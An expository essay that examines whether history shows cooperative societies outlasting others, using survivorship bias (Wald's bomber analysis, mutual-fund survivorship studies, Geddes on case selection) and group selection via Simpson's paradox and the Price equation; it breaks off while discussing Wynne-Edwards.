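# Does History Reward Cooperative Societies? Survivorship Bias and Selection Among Groups

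## The claim that history rewards cooperative societies

Many writers on history, evolution and politics have argued that cooperation helps societies survive in the long run, because societies whose members helped one another outlasted, conquered or absorbed those whose members did not. They cite as evidence the peoples and states that exist today, which they take to be the heirs of the cooperative ones. The main doubt about this argument is that it may suffer from survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted while those that did not are missing. Interviews with the owners of fifty-year-old firms might show that nearly all of them took large risks early on, but this would prove little if most of the firms that went bankrupt had also taken large risks. Similarly, if many cooperative peoples disappeared and left little trace, a survey of the survivors would make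 cooperation look safer than it was.

### The main versions of the claim

Charles Darwin gave the claim its classic form in *The Descent of Man*. He imagined two competing tribes in the same country, alike except that one has many brave, sympathetic and faithful members who warn, help and defend each other. That tribe would win and spread until another tribe, still richer in these qualities, overcame it, so the qualities would advance although no single tribe stayed dominant. Such a tribe, he wrote, "would be victorious over most other tribes; and this would be natural selection". Natural selection is the process by which variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common, and Darwin applied it here to whole tribes. According to Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, Darwin wanted to show that natural selection could account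 for even the noblest parts of human morality.

Darwin saw a difficulty in his own argument. The bravest men, who were always ready to go to the front, would on average die in larger numbers than others and leave fewer children, so bravery ought to become rarer within any one tribe. He replied that people learn to help those who help them back, and that the love of praise and the dread of blame lead them to do much more. He added that a man who died for glory might do his tribe more good by his example than by leaving children.

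Darwin's evidence was weaker than his reasoning. He pointed to the relics of forgotten tribes found across America and on remote Pacific islands, which show that peoples vanish but are very little help in judging whether their members were loyal to each other. In the same chapter he credited the expansion of "civilised nations" mainly to their arts, which he considered products of the intellect, and he conceded that it was "very difficult to form any judgment" why one tribe had succeeded and another had not.

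Much later, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that the world had about half a million polities, or independent political units from villages to empires, around 1500 BC. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the lecture published in 2005 that gave this estimate, he put the number at the time at 193, or about one for every 2,600 in 1500 BC. Even this ratio understates the losses, because villages kept growing and splitting after 1500 BC while larger units absorbed them faster than they formed. In his earlier paper, *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, Carneiro held that people lived in independent bands or villages for some two million years and began to join them into larger units only around 5000 BC.

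Carneiro's figure is one man's rough estimate, and a raw count treats a village and an empire as equals. A chapter of the 2024 book *More People, Fewer States*, *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, gets round the second problem by means of the "effective number", a measure that political scientists use for counting parties. The usual formula takes each unit's share of the total, squares the shares, adds them up and divides one by the result:

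N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

If one state holds 90 per cent of the land and ten others hold 1 per cent each, there are eleven states but the effective number is about 1.2. The effective number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years, whether the shares are of area or of population. If these trends continued, there would be a single world state around the year 3700 by area, or around the year 5000 by population. The chapter warns against reading these dates as predictions, because the number and size of states have often changed thoroughly within a hundred years, and similar reversals are likely in future.

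So the consolidation is real, though uneven. Cooperation may not have driven it, and Carneiro thought the main driver was war. Villages fought both in Amazonia and on the coast of Peru. In Amazonia the losers could move and clear another patch of forest, but in Peru's river valleys, hemmed in by desert, mountains and sea, they had nowhere to go and had to submit. Conquered villages became chiefdoms, and chiefdoms that conquered other chiefdoms became states. In *The Circumscription Theory*, Carneiro sorts accounts of how states began into voluntaristic ones, in which villages peacefully give up their independence out of self-interest, and coercive ones. He rejected the voluntaristic kind because of what *Sociocultural Systems* calls the "demonstrated inability" of independent units to relinquish their sovereignty without outside pressure. A reply to him, *Political Integration without Warfare*,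 cites the United Nations and the European Common Market as cases of integration by consent, and suggests that historical records may exaggerate the role of conquest. If they do, the records are skewed even for the mergers that did take place.

The American journalist Robert Wright drew a hopeful conclusion from the same long consolidation. In *Nonzero* (2000), he borrowed the idea of a non-zero-sum game, in which both players can come out ahead, from game theory and argued that cultural evolution keeps widening the range of such games people play. In his account, societies that organise these games well grow richer and stronger, which puts pressure on their neighbours to do the same.

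Scott Alexander (2014), in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, used the claim to answer a critic who held that people with an important cause should lie about and insult their enemies whenever it works, and that liberals who refuse are choosing to lose. Alexander argues that civilisation consists of agreements to give up such weapons, and that these agreements have brought enormous gains to both sides. His examples are the Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended the fighting between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, and the First Amendment, which keeps the American government out of religious quarrels. He thinks agreements can hold in two ways when no authority enforces them. Some norms arise and persist as long as people punish the occasional offender. Others spread because the people who keep them form a community so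 much more pleasant to live in that outsiders join on its terms or fall behind.

He then turns to historical examples. The early Christians faced the Roman Empire without fighting back and eventually won it over, and Gandhi and Martin Luther King won too. Alexander also borrows a list from Mencius Moldbug, a blogger hostile to liberalism, of conflicts that the more liberal side won, from the English Civil War to the Second World War. The list is an odd choice, since armies settled every conflict on it. Alexander grants that there are counterexamples, including the Jews who resisted the Nazis without violence, and concludes that liberal restraint is a good idea only when there is a certain level of civilisation around it.

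Gabriel Alfour (2023), in *For Civilization and Against Niceness*, replied that Alexander had conflated being nice, meaning pleasant to be around, with being civil, meaning faithful to shared rules. The two often conflict. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from being nice to each other, because customers gain when firms compete hard within the rules. A defence lawyer serves the court by fighting the prosecutor as fiercely as the code of conduct permits. Scientists who are too polite to attack bad research let it stand. Alfour adds that rules survive only if somebody punishes those who break them, and that a norm of niceness makes punishing them harder. Their disagreement is narrower than their titles suggest, because Alexander accepts open disagreement and wants to shut persistent liars out of the community. But Alfour's distinction matters for the historical evidence, because if civil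 rules backed by courts and prisons produced the victories of liberal societies, those victories are weak evidence for kindness.

### Cooperation, coordination, coercion and success

Much of the dispute turns on which trait the winners had, and three candidates are easy to confuse.

- **Cooperation** means bearing a cost, or forgoing a gain, in a way that benefits other members of one's group. Darwin's tribesman who dies rather than betray his comrades is cooperating.
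- **Coordination** means acting to a common plan or rule, whether people follow it willingly or under threat. Drivers who all keep to the right are coordinating, and it costs them next to nothing.
- **Coercion** means obtaining contributions by force or the threat of it. In the sixteenth century Coosa, a chiefdom in what is now northern Georgia, took tribute from smaller chiefdoms that it had conquered. When one of them stopped paying, Carneiro relates, Coosa sent a punitive expedition and got Spanish soldiers to help.

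Alfour's lawyer cooperates in this sense if he gives up a trick that would have won him the case, even if he is unpleasant in court. A charming official who takes bribes is not cooperating. The definition also leaves out generosity to strangers, which is a large part of what Alexander admires in the early Christians.

Most institutions combine all three. In Slate Star Codex's *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness*, Alexander describes a rancher who refuses on grounds of conscience to pay his taxes and is arrested. Alexander finds taxation tolerable, unlike robbery, because the state coerces people by a consistent procedure that everyone can foresee. One of the rancher's neighbours may pay gladly and another only from fear of the police, but the tax rolls look the same either way. Historians often face this problem, because what survives of a vanished state is often a wall,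 a canal or a list of soldiers. Such remains show that many people acted to a common plan, but not how many of them wanted to. Darwin's list of winning qualities is similarly ambiguous, because it includes obedience alongside sympathy and courage, on the ground that any government is better than none.

"Success" is also ambiguous. A society may last, expand or be copied, and it often does one without the others. When Carneiro went to live among the Kuikuru of central Brazil in 1953, they governed themselves in a single village of about 145 people. The Inca empire had been far more successful by size, ruling some ten million, but the Spanish had destroyed it four centuries earlier. Rome conquered the Greek cities and then took up Greek learning, so the conquest ended their independence but helped to spread their culture. Wright's and Alexander's versions of the claim rely heavily on copying,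 whereas Darwin's depends on one tribe replacing another. Evidence for one kind of success is therefore not evidence for the others unless someone shows that they are linked.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument from history needs four premises.

1. Societies differed in how well their members cooperated, and they passed the difference on.
2. The more cooperative societies lasted or spread more often than the less cooperative ones, counting those that vanished.
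3. They did so because they cooperated, and not through luck, force, size or location.
4. The pattern carries over to the cases that people now care about.

Darwin worried about the first premise. If brave men die young and cowards live to raise children, a tribe's advantage may disappear within a few generations, before it has had time to matter. Some process, such as inheritance, teaching, praise or punishment, has to keep groups different from one another and each group fairly constant over time.

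Rival explanations challenge the third premise. Carneiro argues that geography was decisive, because the same kind of village warfare produced states in Peru but none in the open forest. Peter Turchin, in sources including *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (2009), also starts from war, but argues that it favoured well-organised societies over others. Conquest by force can also depend on cooperation, because an army may hold together through its soldiers' trust in one another, as Darwin said of disciplined troops. To support the third premise, a comparison would have to show that cooperation made a difference among societies with similar size, weapons and land.

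The fourth premise gets the least attention in popular versions of the argument, and it may well be the weakest. A pattern that held among half a million villages, each with rivals nearby, might not hold among fewer than two hundred states. It could not work the same way under a single world state, which would have no competitor to replace it if it went bad. Alexander's inference from nations and churches to arguments on Facebook is a large extrapolation too, but of a different kind.

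Survivorship bias mainly undermines the second premise's clause about counting the societies that vanished. Alexander came to see this problem in *The Early Christian Strategy*, on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten. He starts from Robert Axelrod's 1980 tournament, in which computer programs played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. The winning program, Tit for Tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's last move. A program that always cooperated did badly because others could exploit it without retaliation. The early Christians behaved much like that losing program yet took over the empire, and Alexander asks whether they were just lucky. The Quakers kept to their pacifism for a long time, then gave up the government of Pennsylvania in the 1750s so that others could fight a war. The Cathars,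 a medieval sect, may have kept to theirs to the end, but their enemies killed them off so thoroughly that it is hard to be sure. A list of movements that won by loving their enemies will always include the Christians and tend to leave out the Cathars.

The objection also applies to the third premise, since a few lucky survivors can look as if they had a winning trait. Kristian Rönn extends it to the whole history of life, arguing that only a planet where life lasted can have observers to look back on that history.

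The conclusion may still be true. The missing societies include quarrelsome ones as well as cooperative ones, and a band that broke up over how to divide its loot probably left even less behind than the Cathars did. If quarrelsome societies disappeared faster than cooperative ones, a full count would support the case for cooperation more strongly than the survivors alone do.

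## How survivorship bias distorts a comparison, and when it does not

The missing societies could strengthen or weaken the case for cooperation, depending on how common cooperation was at the start and how quickly cooperative and uncooperative societies disappeared. These quantities determine the mix of societies that survives, and the arithmetic is easiest to follow in the best-known example of survivorship bias, which is about bombers.

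### Wald's aircraft

During the Second World War the mathematician Abraham Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked on problems for the American military. In the popular story, officers wanted to armour the fuselage of bombers because returning planes had most of their bullet holes there and few around the engines. Wald told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back.

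In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman searched for the story's sources and found very little support for its dramatic parts. He found Wald's own memoranda, which are dry and technical, and two vague remarks in a memoir by Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Casselman later learned of another note in which Wallis confirmed the core of the story, that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most holes and that Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits fell evenly over the plane. The memoranda were nearly lost. Wallis found them in a box when he moved house, and the analyst who sorted through it thought most of the contents weren't worth keeping and saved only Wald's papers.

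The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted these in 1980 as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. One of them works through an invented mission on which 400 planes set out and 359 return, with 202 hits among them. The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the exposed area, so they should take about 26.9 per cent of the hits. On the returning planes they have only 39 hits, or 19.3 per cent. Wald treats the shortfall as a measure of how deadly engine hits are. If the chance of surviving an average hit is 0.85, then

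chance of surviving an engine hit = (0.193 / 0.269) × 0.85 = 0.61

The fuselage has 34.6 per cent of the area and 38.6 per cent of the hits on returning aircraft, and the same calculation gives a 0.95 chance of surviving a hit there. So the part with the most holes is one of the safest places to take a hit. Casselman thought Wald offered no advice on what to do about this, but Wald does mention in the last memorandum that such results can guide where to place armour.

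Wald got the figure of 0.85 by working out how many planes were missing. If a plane has a chance q of surviving each hit, then only a fraction q² of the planes that took two hits will return, and dividing the number of returners with two hits by q² gives the number there were before any fell. The 359 returning planes included 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Since 240 of the original 400 escaped without a scratch, the other 160 must all have taken at least one hit:

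68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, assuming that enemy fire brought down every lost plane and that earlier hits do not make the next one more dangerous.

Wald therefore needed two facts that he could not get by inspecting the returning planes: how many planes set out, and how hits would spread over a plane if they did no damage. He could learn the second from the scatter of the guns or by firing dummy bullets. Without it, the problem has no solution. Suppose that every hole on the returning planes is in the front half. This would happen if the enemy never hit the back half, but also if every hit there were fatal.

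### The founding share

For societies, the counterpart of the dummy-bullet test is the founding share, the proportion of all societies that had a trait at the start, before any disappeared. The relation is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of societies with the trait divided by the number without it:

odds among survivors = founding odds × (survival rate with the trait / survival rate without it)

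This is Wald's formula applied to societies instead of hits. It comes from multiplying the starting size of each group by its survival rate, then dividing one product by the other.

If 80 of 100 societies are cooperative and 10 per cent of each kind survive, a survey of the ten survivors will find eight cooperative societies, although cooperation did not improve any society's chance of surviving. Cooperative societies made up 80 per cent of the original group, and equal survival rates left that share unchanged.

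The survivors can also mislead about the direction of the effect. Suppose that 90 societies are cooperative and 10 per cent of them survive, while 10 are uncooperative and 30 per cent of them survive. That leaves nine cooperative societies and three uncooperative ones. Three quarters of the survivors cooperate, yet cooperation cut a society's chance of survival to a third. Other histories could have left exactly the same twelve survivors:

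| Founded: cooperative / uncooperative | Survival of the cooperative | Survival of the uncooperative | Survivors: cooperative / uncooperative | Effect of cooperation on survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 18% | 6% | 9 / 3 | triples it |
| 75 / 25 | 12% | 12% | 9 / 3 | none |
| 90 / 10 | 10% | 30% | 9 / 3 | cuts it to a third |

The error can also make cooperation look less useful than it is. Suppose only 10 of 100 societies had been cooperative, and 30 per cent of them survived, against 10 per cent of the rest. Only three of the twelve survivors would be cooperative. Someone looking at those survivors would conclude that cooperation does not help societies last, when it had tripled their chance of surviving.

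The argument from history is therefore missing a number that we cannot get by examining the survivors more closely. A common trait will be common among survivors whether or not it helps them survive. Jerker Denrell, then a professor of organisational behaviour at Stanford, illustrated this for his students by noting that all successful executives brush their teeth (Krakovsky 2004). Similarly, if nearly every early band of foragers shared its food, then nearly every people alive today descends from food-sharers, and would even if sharing had been a mild handicap.

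Wald showed that even when nobody knows how hits would be distributed across a plane, one can calculate a minimum chance of surviving a hit on a given part, by assuming that only that part is vulnerable and attributing every loss to it. The same method works for societies, but the result is very loose. If 100 societies began and nine cooperative and three uncooperative ones remain, between 9 and 97 of the original societies could have been cooperative. Cooperation could have multiplied the chance of survival by about thirty or divided it by about eleven. Wald's minimum is useful only when a good many planes return, and if Carneiro's estimate of how many polities have vanished is even roughly right, the minimum for societies is practically zero.

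The rule also assumes that societies keep their traits and that no new societies form. When societies split, reform or copy their neighbours, the odds also change, so a rise in cooperation may not result from any society's disappearance.

### False patterns among the survivors

Survivorship bias can also create a link between two traits that were unrelated at the start. This matters for the third premise, that societies lasted because they cooperated and not because of something else. Suppose societies can be cooperative or not, and well placed or not, meaning that they have good land and natural defences. There are 100 societies in each of the four combinations, so cooperation is equally common in good and bad locations. Of the societies with both advantages, 80 per cent survive, compared with 40 per cent of those with one and 10 per cent of those with neither.

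| | Founded | Survive |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, well placed | 100 | 80 |
| Uncooperative, well placed | 100 | 40 |
| Cooperative, badly placed | 100 | 40 |
| Uncooperative, badly placed | 100 | 10 |

Among the 120 well-placed survivors, 80 (67 per cent) are cooperative, compared with 40 of the 50 badly placed survivors (80 per cent). The share is higher among the badly placed because nearly all the uncooperative societies on bad land died out. A historian who knew only the survivors might well conclude instead that hardship teaches people to help one another and that comfort makes them selfish, though neither happened.

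The false link appears because cooperation raises survival fourfold for badly placed societies but only doubles it for well placed ones. If 20 per cent of the societies with neither advantage had survived, cooperation would have doubled survival on both kinds of land, and 67 per cent of the survivors on each would have been cooperative. So a trait that affects survival does not always produce a spurious pattern. But nobody could tell from the survivors whether the two advantages combined in this way.

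In this example cooperation does help, and someone who knew all 400 societies could show it by comparing those on land of the same quality (80 against 40 on good land, 40 against 10 on bad). Someone who knew only the survivors could not make this comparison. Matching survivors by land, size or weapons helps guard against rival explanations, but it does not supply the missing data on the societies that failed.

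### Luck

Even when nothing about a society affects its chances, one society can still end up dominant. In a simple model, 1,024 polities go to war in pairs. A coin flip decides each war, and the winner absorbs the loser and keeps its own customs. This leaves 512 polities after one round, 256 after two, and a single empire after ten. Each polity had one chance in 1,024 of becoming that empire, but one of them was bound to. The empire's historians could easily but wrongly credit its ten straight victories to its law code, its religion or a habit of mutual help.

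If half the polities are cooperative at the outset and chance alone decides every war, the final winner has a 50 per cent chance of being cooperative. If cooperative polities instead win 60 per cent of their wars against uncooperative ones, the chance that a surviving polity is cooperative rises to 55 per cent after the first round and to about 89 per cent for the final winner after ten rounds. A cooperative winner is therefore less than twice as likely when cooperation gives an advantage as when everything is luck, so a single winner is poor evidence of whether cooperation helps.

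The early losers would be much better evidence. In the first round, about 256 wars set a cooperative polity against an uncooperative one. If luck alone decided them, the cooperative side would win about 128 and only rarely more than 144. With a 60 per cent chance of winning each war, it would win about 154. We could therefore detect the advantage quite reliably from a list of those wars, but not from the last empire alone.

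Luck also distorts how people see the losers. Linnainmaa (2010), in *Reverse Survivorship Bias*, noted that investment funds often close after a run of bad results that is partly due to bad luck. Their records therefore make them look worse than they were, by about 1 per cent a year on average. If states likewise tend to fall after a plague or a series of droughts, a historian who judges their institutions by their last decades will be too harsh. Complete records of the failed states would not be enough to correct this, because the period just before a collapse would still be unrepresentative.

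### Practices that raise the stakes

Practices that raise the chance of both total loss and large gains look much better than they are when only survivors are compared. Suppose 100 rulers stake everything on conquest and another 100 stay at home. The cautious rulers keep one province each. Of the bold ones, 80 lose everything and 20 finish with five provinces each, so both groups average one province per ruler. Among the states that still exist, however, the bold hold five provinces each and the cautious hold one, and every large state got there by conquest. If only 10 of the bold had succeeded, boldness would have halved the average, but the surviving bold states would still be five times as large as the cautious ones.

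Denrell made this argument about companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Managers learn from the firms they can observe, which are mostly survivors, and business books concentrate on the most successful of those. He showed that risky practices unrelated to performance among all firms can seem to improve it among survivors. According to Krakovsky, the idea came to him at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised them for persisting after early failures and winning support from sceptics, and Denrell realized that people would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

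Refusing to fight back could well be a practice of this kind, if it usually gets a movement destroyed and occasionally, as with the early Christians, converts an empire. Denrell also observes that the record of a bad strategy disappears when a firm abandons it, even if the firm survives. Someone who counts surviving movements will include the Quakers but miss their abandoned attempt to govern Pennsylvania without going to war.

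Survivorship bias may make ordinary cooperation inside a group look less useful than it is. Villagers who pool their harvests have something like insurance, which should make both famine and spectacular growth less likely. Denrell found that practices which spread resources widely look inferior among survivors, for the same reason that gambles look superior. If cooperation works this way, studying only the greatest empires would understate what it did for the many societies that simply got by.

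### When survival is the effect

Whether missing failures distort a comparison depends on what is being measured. An investor who leaves out failed funds will get the wrong figure for what the average fund earned. But someone who asks whether cooperation helps societies last is studying disappearance itself. If half of all societies were cooperative at the start and three quarters of the survivors are, then cooperative societies survived three times as often as the others, and the change in the mix is the effect being studied. A defender who replies that there is no bias, because the argument claims that uncooperative societies die out, is therefore half right.

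Whether survivorship bias distorts the comparison depends on whether the starting mix of societies is known or merely assumed. Popular versions of the argument tend to assume, without saying so, that cooperative and uncooperative societies started out about equally common. Under that assumption the survivors do support the conclusion, but the conclusion then depends on a starting mix that nobody has established.

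Data on surviving societies are enough when the question is only about societies that exist now, such as how many of them hold elections. They are also enough when survival was unrelated to the traits under study, because the survivors are then a fair sample of all societies, including those that died out. But no one can confirm that survival was unrelated to those traits by looking only at survivors.

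To separate a real effect of cooperation from a high founding share, a researcher needs a complete roster, a list that follows societies from their founding and so includes failures as well as survivors. The roster should give each society's dates and some measure of cooperation from early in its life. From these the researcher can calculate the hazard, the chance that a society still in existence will end within the next period. Suppose that 2 per cent of cooperative societies and 3 per cent of uncooperative ones end in each generation. After 100 generations, 13 per cent of the first kind remain and 5 per cent of the second. But in any single generation, among 100 societies of each kind, the difference is two endings against three, which chance could easily produce or reverse, so a roster of a few dozen cases is unlikely to show whether cooperation helps societies survive.

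Working with hazards also solves two practical problems. A society that still exists has no final lifespan, but it can count as having survived every period up to now. A society that entered the written record only once it was large should count from the date it entered, because similar societies may have failed earlier without being recorded, and counting its early years would include its survival but omit their failures. Even the large historical databases have many gaps for early societies, and for the survival of life on Earth nobody has a list of comparable cases at all, since observers exist only where life survived.

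A complete list of societies, including those that died out, removes survivorship bias, but it does not prove that cooperation made societies last longer. If most cooperative societies had started on good land, they would have lasted longer for that reason too, so the researcher would still need to compare them with uncooperative societies on similar land.

### Measuring the bias in investment funds

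Finance has good records of funds that no longer exist, so researchers can calculate how far a study of survivors alone would have misled them. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, gathered data on all the American mutual funds they could find that invested in a broad range of shares between 1962 and 1995. Of these 2,071 funds, 1,346 were still operating at the end. The researchers compared each fund's return with the return expected from the market and three other well-known patterns in share prices. The survivors fell short by 0.07 per cent a month, the funds that had disappeared by 0.33 per cent, and all funds together by 0.15 per cent. Studying only the survivors would therefore have understated the average shortfall by about half, an error of roughly 1 per cent a year.

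The error was much smaller over short periods, rising from 0.07 per cent in one-year samples to about 1 per cent a year in samples longer than fifteen years. Carhart and colleagues explain that funds seem to close after several years of poor results, so each year's return affects several decisions about whether to close a fund. In a long sample, most returns come from funds that survived all of these decisions, whereas the final year's returns come from funds that have survived only one. The bias therefore grows with the length of the sample, though ever more slowly. If one bad year were enough to close a fund, the yearly bias would be the same for samples of any length.

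Societies also seem likely to fall after accumulated troubles more often than after a single bad year, and historians study them over centuries. About two thirds of the funds survived, a low rate of loss compared with that of ancient polities. The distortion in history could be much larger than in finance, but nobody can apply the finance estimate to history, because cooperation is much harder to measure than returns. Carhart and colleagues do extend their warning to comparisons of national stock markets. Researchers often use these comparisons to see which features go with good returns, and missing data on failed markets can distort the answer.

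Even this database had no returns for 53 of the vanished funds, often because they were too small to appear in any publication, so the true bias was probably somewhat larger than the measured one. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, used a neater design. They followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they worked out what the absorbed fund's investors received under the merger terms instead of treating the fund as a total loss.

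A group can disappear from a record without having failed. In the American data, the funds that closed outright had done much worse than the ones that merged. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, found a clearer case in an Indian index of smaller companies. Of the 1,437 companies that belonged to it between 2016 and 2025, 82.5 per cent had left, but a third of the full list had left because they had grown too big for the index. The current members alone appeared to have returned 26.17 per cent a year, against 21.23 per cent for the full list. The exchange does not publish past membership, so Ranse had to infer it from trading records, which makes the exact gap less certain than the American one. A polity that joins a federation on good terms likewise leaves the list of independent states, and counting it as a failure would make cooperation look more dangerous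 than it is.

### Choosing cases by their outcome

Sometimes records of the failures exist, but the researcher leaves them out. The political scientist Barbara Geddes examined this practice in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990). Many scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose economies had grown very fast, and noticed that their governments tightly controlled workers. They concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

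Geddes scored labour repression in developing countries from 1, for free unions and frequent legal strikes, to 4, for banned or wholly controlled unions or severe violence against workers, and compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. Within East Asia, repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world it accounted for 7 per cent, and the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed their workers just as often as fast-growing ones did. She cautioned that such a simple test cannot refute the theory, since other factors might be hiding a real link.

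Choosing cases by region can introduce the same bias as choosing successes, as the East Asian result shows. Growth in East Asia averaged 5.2 per cent a year, against 1.0 per cent in Africa, so choosing the region amounted to choosing by outcome. A history of cooperation that drew most of its cases from Western Europe would run a similar risk.

Geddes tried the same approach on the sociologist Theda Skocpol's theory that foreign military threats set off revolutions in countries with a certain social structure. Skocpol had studied France, Russia and China, along with a few contrasting cases. Geddes found nine Latin American countries with a similar structure and looked for revolutions within twenty years of a lost war that had involved invasion or loss of territory. Only Bolivia fitted the theory, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution in 1952. Seven other defeats led to no revolution, and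 the revolutions in Mexico and Nicaragua followed no such defeat.

The choice of end date can distort a comparison just as much. The economist Albert Hirschman used figures for Chilean inflation that stopped in 1961 when he suggested that rival groups would learn in time that inflation was futile. Prices had risen by 33 per cent in 1959 but by only 5 and 10 per cent in the next two years. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. Histories of cooperation nearly always end in the present, which is a natural place to stop but is itself an outcome of the history they describe. A list of victories by liberal states would have looked less impressive if compiled in 1940.

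*Insights and Pitfalls* considers how far such warnings apply to detailed case studies. It accepts that researchers should worry about the bias even if they do not aim to generalize, but finds that misunderstandings have at times stalled the debate. Geddes thought that studying a few successes was a good way to discover possible causes, and objected only to treating it as a test. By that standard, the early Christians are a good source of hypotheses about why kindness might help a group succeed.

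The remedy in her examples was to look up the other countries, but societies that vanished may have left no records to look up. Many arguments about cooperation have both problems, because they rely on famous successes chosen from a record that already lacks many failures.

### Hindsight and the winners' records

Two other errors often get confused with survivorship bias, and a complete roster does not cure either of them.

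Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was predictable all along once people know it. It can operate even when the failures are fully documented. Krakovsky reports Denrell's view that people call the same behaviour visionary when it works and reckless when it does not, even if they know just as much about the firm that failed. A historian may likewise call a victorious people united and a defeated one conformist on much the same evidence. The best protection is to have someone judge how cooperative a society was without knowing what became of it.

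The other error arises when winners write the record. The defeated society is on the list, but its description comes from enemies who may have had a motive to call it treacherous or lawless. Suppose there were 100 cooperative and 100 uncooperative societies, and 10 of each survived, so cooperation made no difference. If chroniclers wrongly describe 30 of the 90 vanished cooperative societies as uncooperative, the list will show 10 survivors among 70 cooperative societies and 10 among 130 uncooperative ones. Cooperation then appears to raise survival from about 8 per cent to 14 per cent, although no society is missing from the count. Adding more cases from the same chronicles would make the false result look more certain. Better evidence would have to come from before the defeat or from outside the victors' control, such as the society's own letters and laws, or the remains of its houses and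 storerooms.

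## Selection among individuals and selection among groups

Even a complete list of societies, including those that failed, would not explain how a habit of helping others survived within any one of them when it put the helpers at a disadvantage. Darwin faced this problem with his brave tribesmen. Free riders, who benefit from others' cooperation without contributing, threaten the first premise of the argument from history, because a cooperative society that fills up with them has no advantage left to pass on. Since the 1960s, biologists have argued over whether competition among groups can make up for what cooperators lose within them.

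### Two villages

In a hypothetical example, two villages have 100 people each. In one, 80 people cooperate by maintaining the irrigation ditches, and in the other, 20 do. Fitness is the number of children a person leaves in the next generation. For simplicity, each child has one parent and behaves as that parent did. Everyone uses the water, so everyone's fitness starts at 1 plus the fraction of the village that cooperates. Cooperators then lose 0.2 for the time they spend digging.

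| | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of free riders | Children of cooperators | Children of free riders | Cooperators' share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First village | 1.6 | 1.8 | 128 | 36 | 80% to 78.0% |
| Second village | 1.0 | 1.2 | 20 | 96 | 20% to 17.2% |
| Both together | | | 148 | 132 | 50% to 52.9% |

In both villages free riders leave 0.2 more children than their cooperative neighbours, because they get the same water and skip the digging. The cooperators' share therefore falls in each village. But the first village grows to 164 people and the second to 116. Most cooperators live in the first, so their share of the combined population rises. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

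### The Price equation

George Price, an American who took up evolutionary theory in London, published a formula in 1970 that can separate these two effects, and he extended it to groups in 1972. In its two-level form it reads

w × Δp = Cov(W, P) + E(W × ΔP)

- **w** is the mean fitness of the whole population, here 280 children from 200 people, or 1.4.
- **Δp** is the change in the cooperators' share of the whole population.
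- **W** is the mean fitness inside one group, here 1.64 in the first village and 1.16 in the second.
- **P** is the cooperators' share of that group, and **ΔP** is the change in that share over the generation.
- **Cov(W, P)**, the between-group term, is the covariance of fitness and cooperation across groups. For each group, multiply the amount by which its fitness exceeds the average by the amount by which its share of cooperators does, then average the results.
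- **E(W × ΔP)**, the within-group term, is the average across groups of the change inside each one, multiplied by its fitness because fast-growing groups count for more.

If the groups start out unequal in size, both averages have to weight each group by its size. The two villages are equal, so the sums are short:

between groups: ½ × [(0.24 × 0.3) + (−0.24 × −0.3)] = 0.072

within groups: ½ × [(1.64 × −0.0195) + (1.16 × −0.0276)] = −0.032

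Together they make 0.040. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.4 gives a rise of 0.029 in the cooperators' share, from 50 to 52.9 per cent. As Cremer, Melbinger and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*, the formula takes everyone's fitness as given, so it does not explain why some people or groups do better than others.

It does show how much depends on the difference between the villages. Suppose the villages exchange some of their members, a representative sample of each, before anyone has children.

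| People who move each way | Cooperators in each village after the move | Cooperators among all children |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 and 20 | 52.9% |
| 10 | 74 and 26 | 50.5% |
| 20 | 68 and 32 | 48.7% |
| 50 | 50 and 50 | 46.4% |

Cooperation still gains a little when ten people move each way, but it loses when twenty do. Once the two villages are alike, the between-group term is zero and only the free riders' advantage remains.

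Keeping the villages apart also helps cooperators only temporarily. If nobody moves and both villages keep growing by the same rules, the cooperators' share of the total population rises to about 60 per cent after five generations. By then nearly everyone lives in the first village, where free riders have been gaining all along, and after eleven generations cooperators are back below half. Cremer and colleagues describe similar temporary rises in growing populations of bacteria. For cooperation to last, something has to keep creating new groups that differ from one another or limit the free riders' advantage within groups. Human villages might stay different despite migration because newcomers can learn the local norms, which they could not do if their behaviour were genetically fixed.

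### Wynne-Edwards and the mice in the haystacks

Before the 1960s many biologists did not do this calculation. The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals hold back from breeding when food is short, because populations that did not would exhaust their food and die out. Turchin, in *For the Good of the Species*, calls this reasoning "naïve" group selection, because its supporters pointed to the benefit for the group or species without working out how the behaviour affected the individuals who practised it. A bird that kept laying while its neighbours held back would leave more chicks than they did, and its descendants, breeding just as freely, would soon take over the flock.

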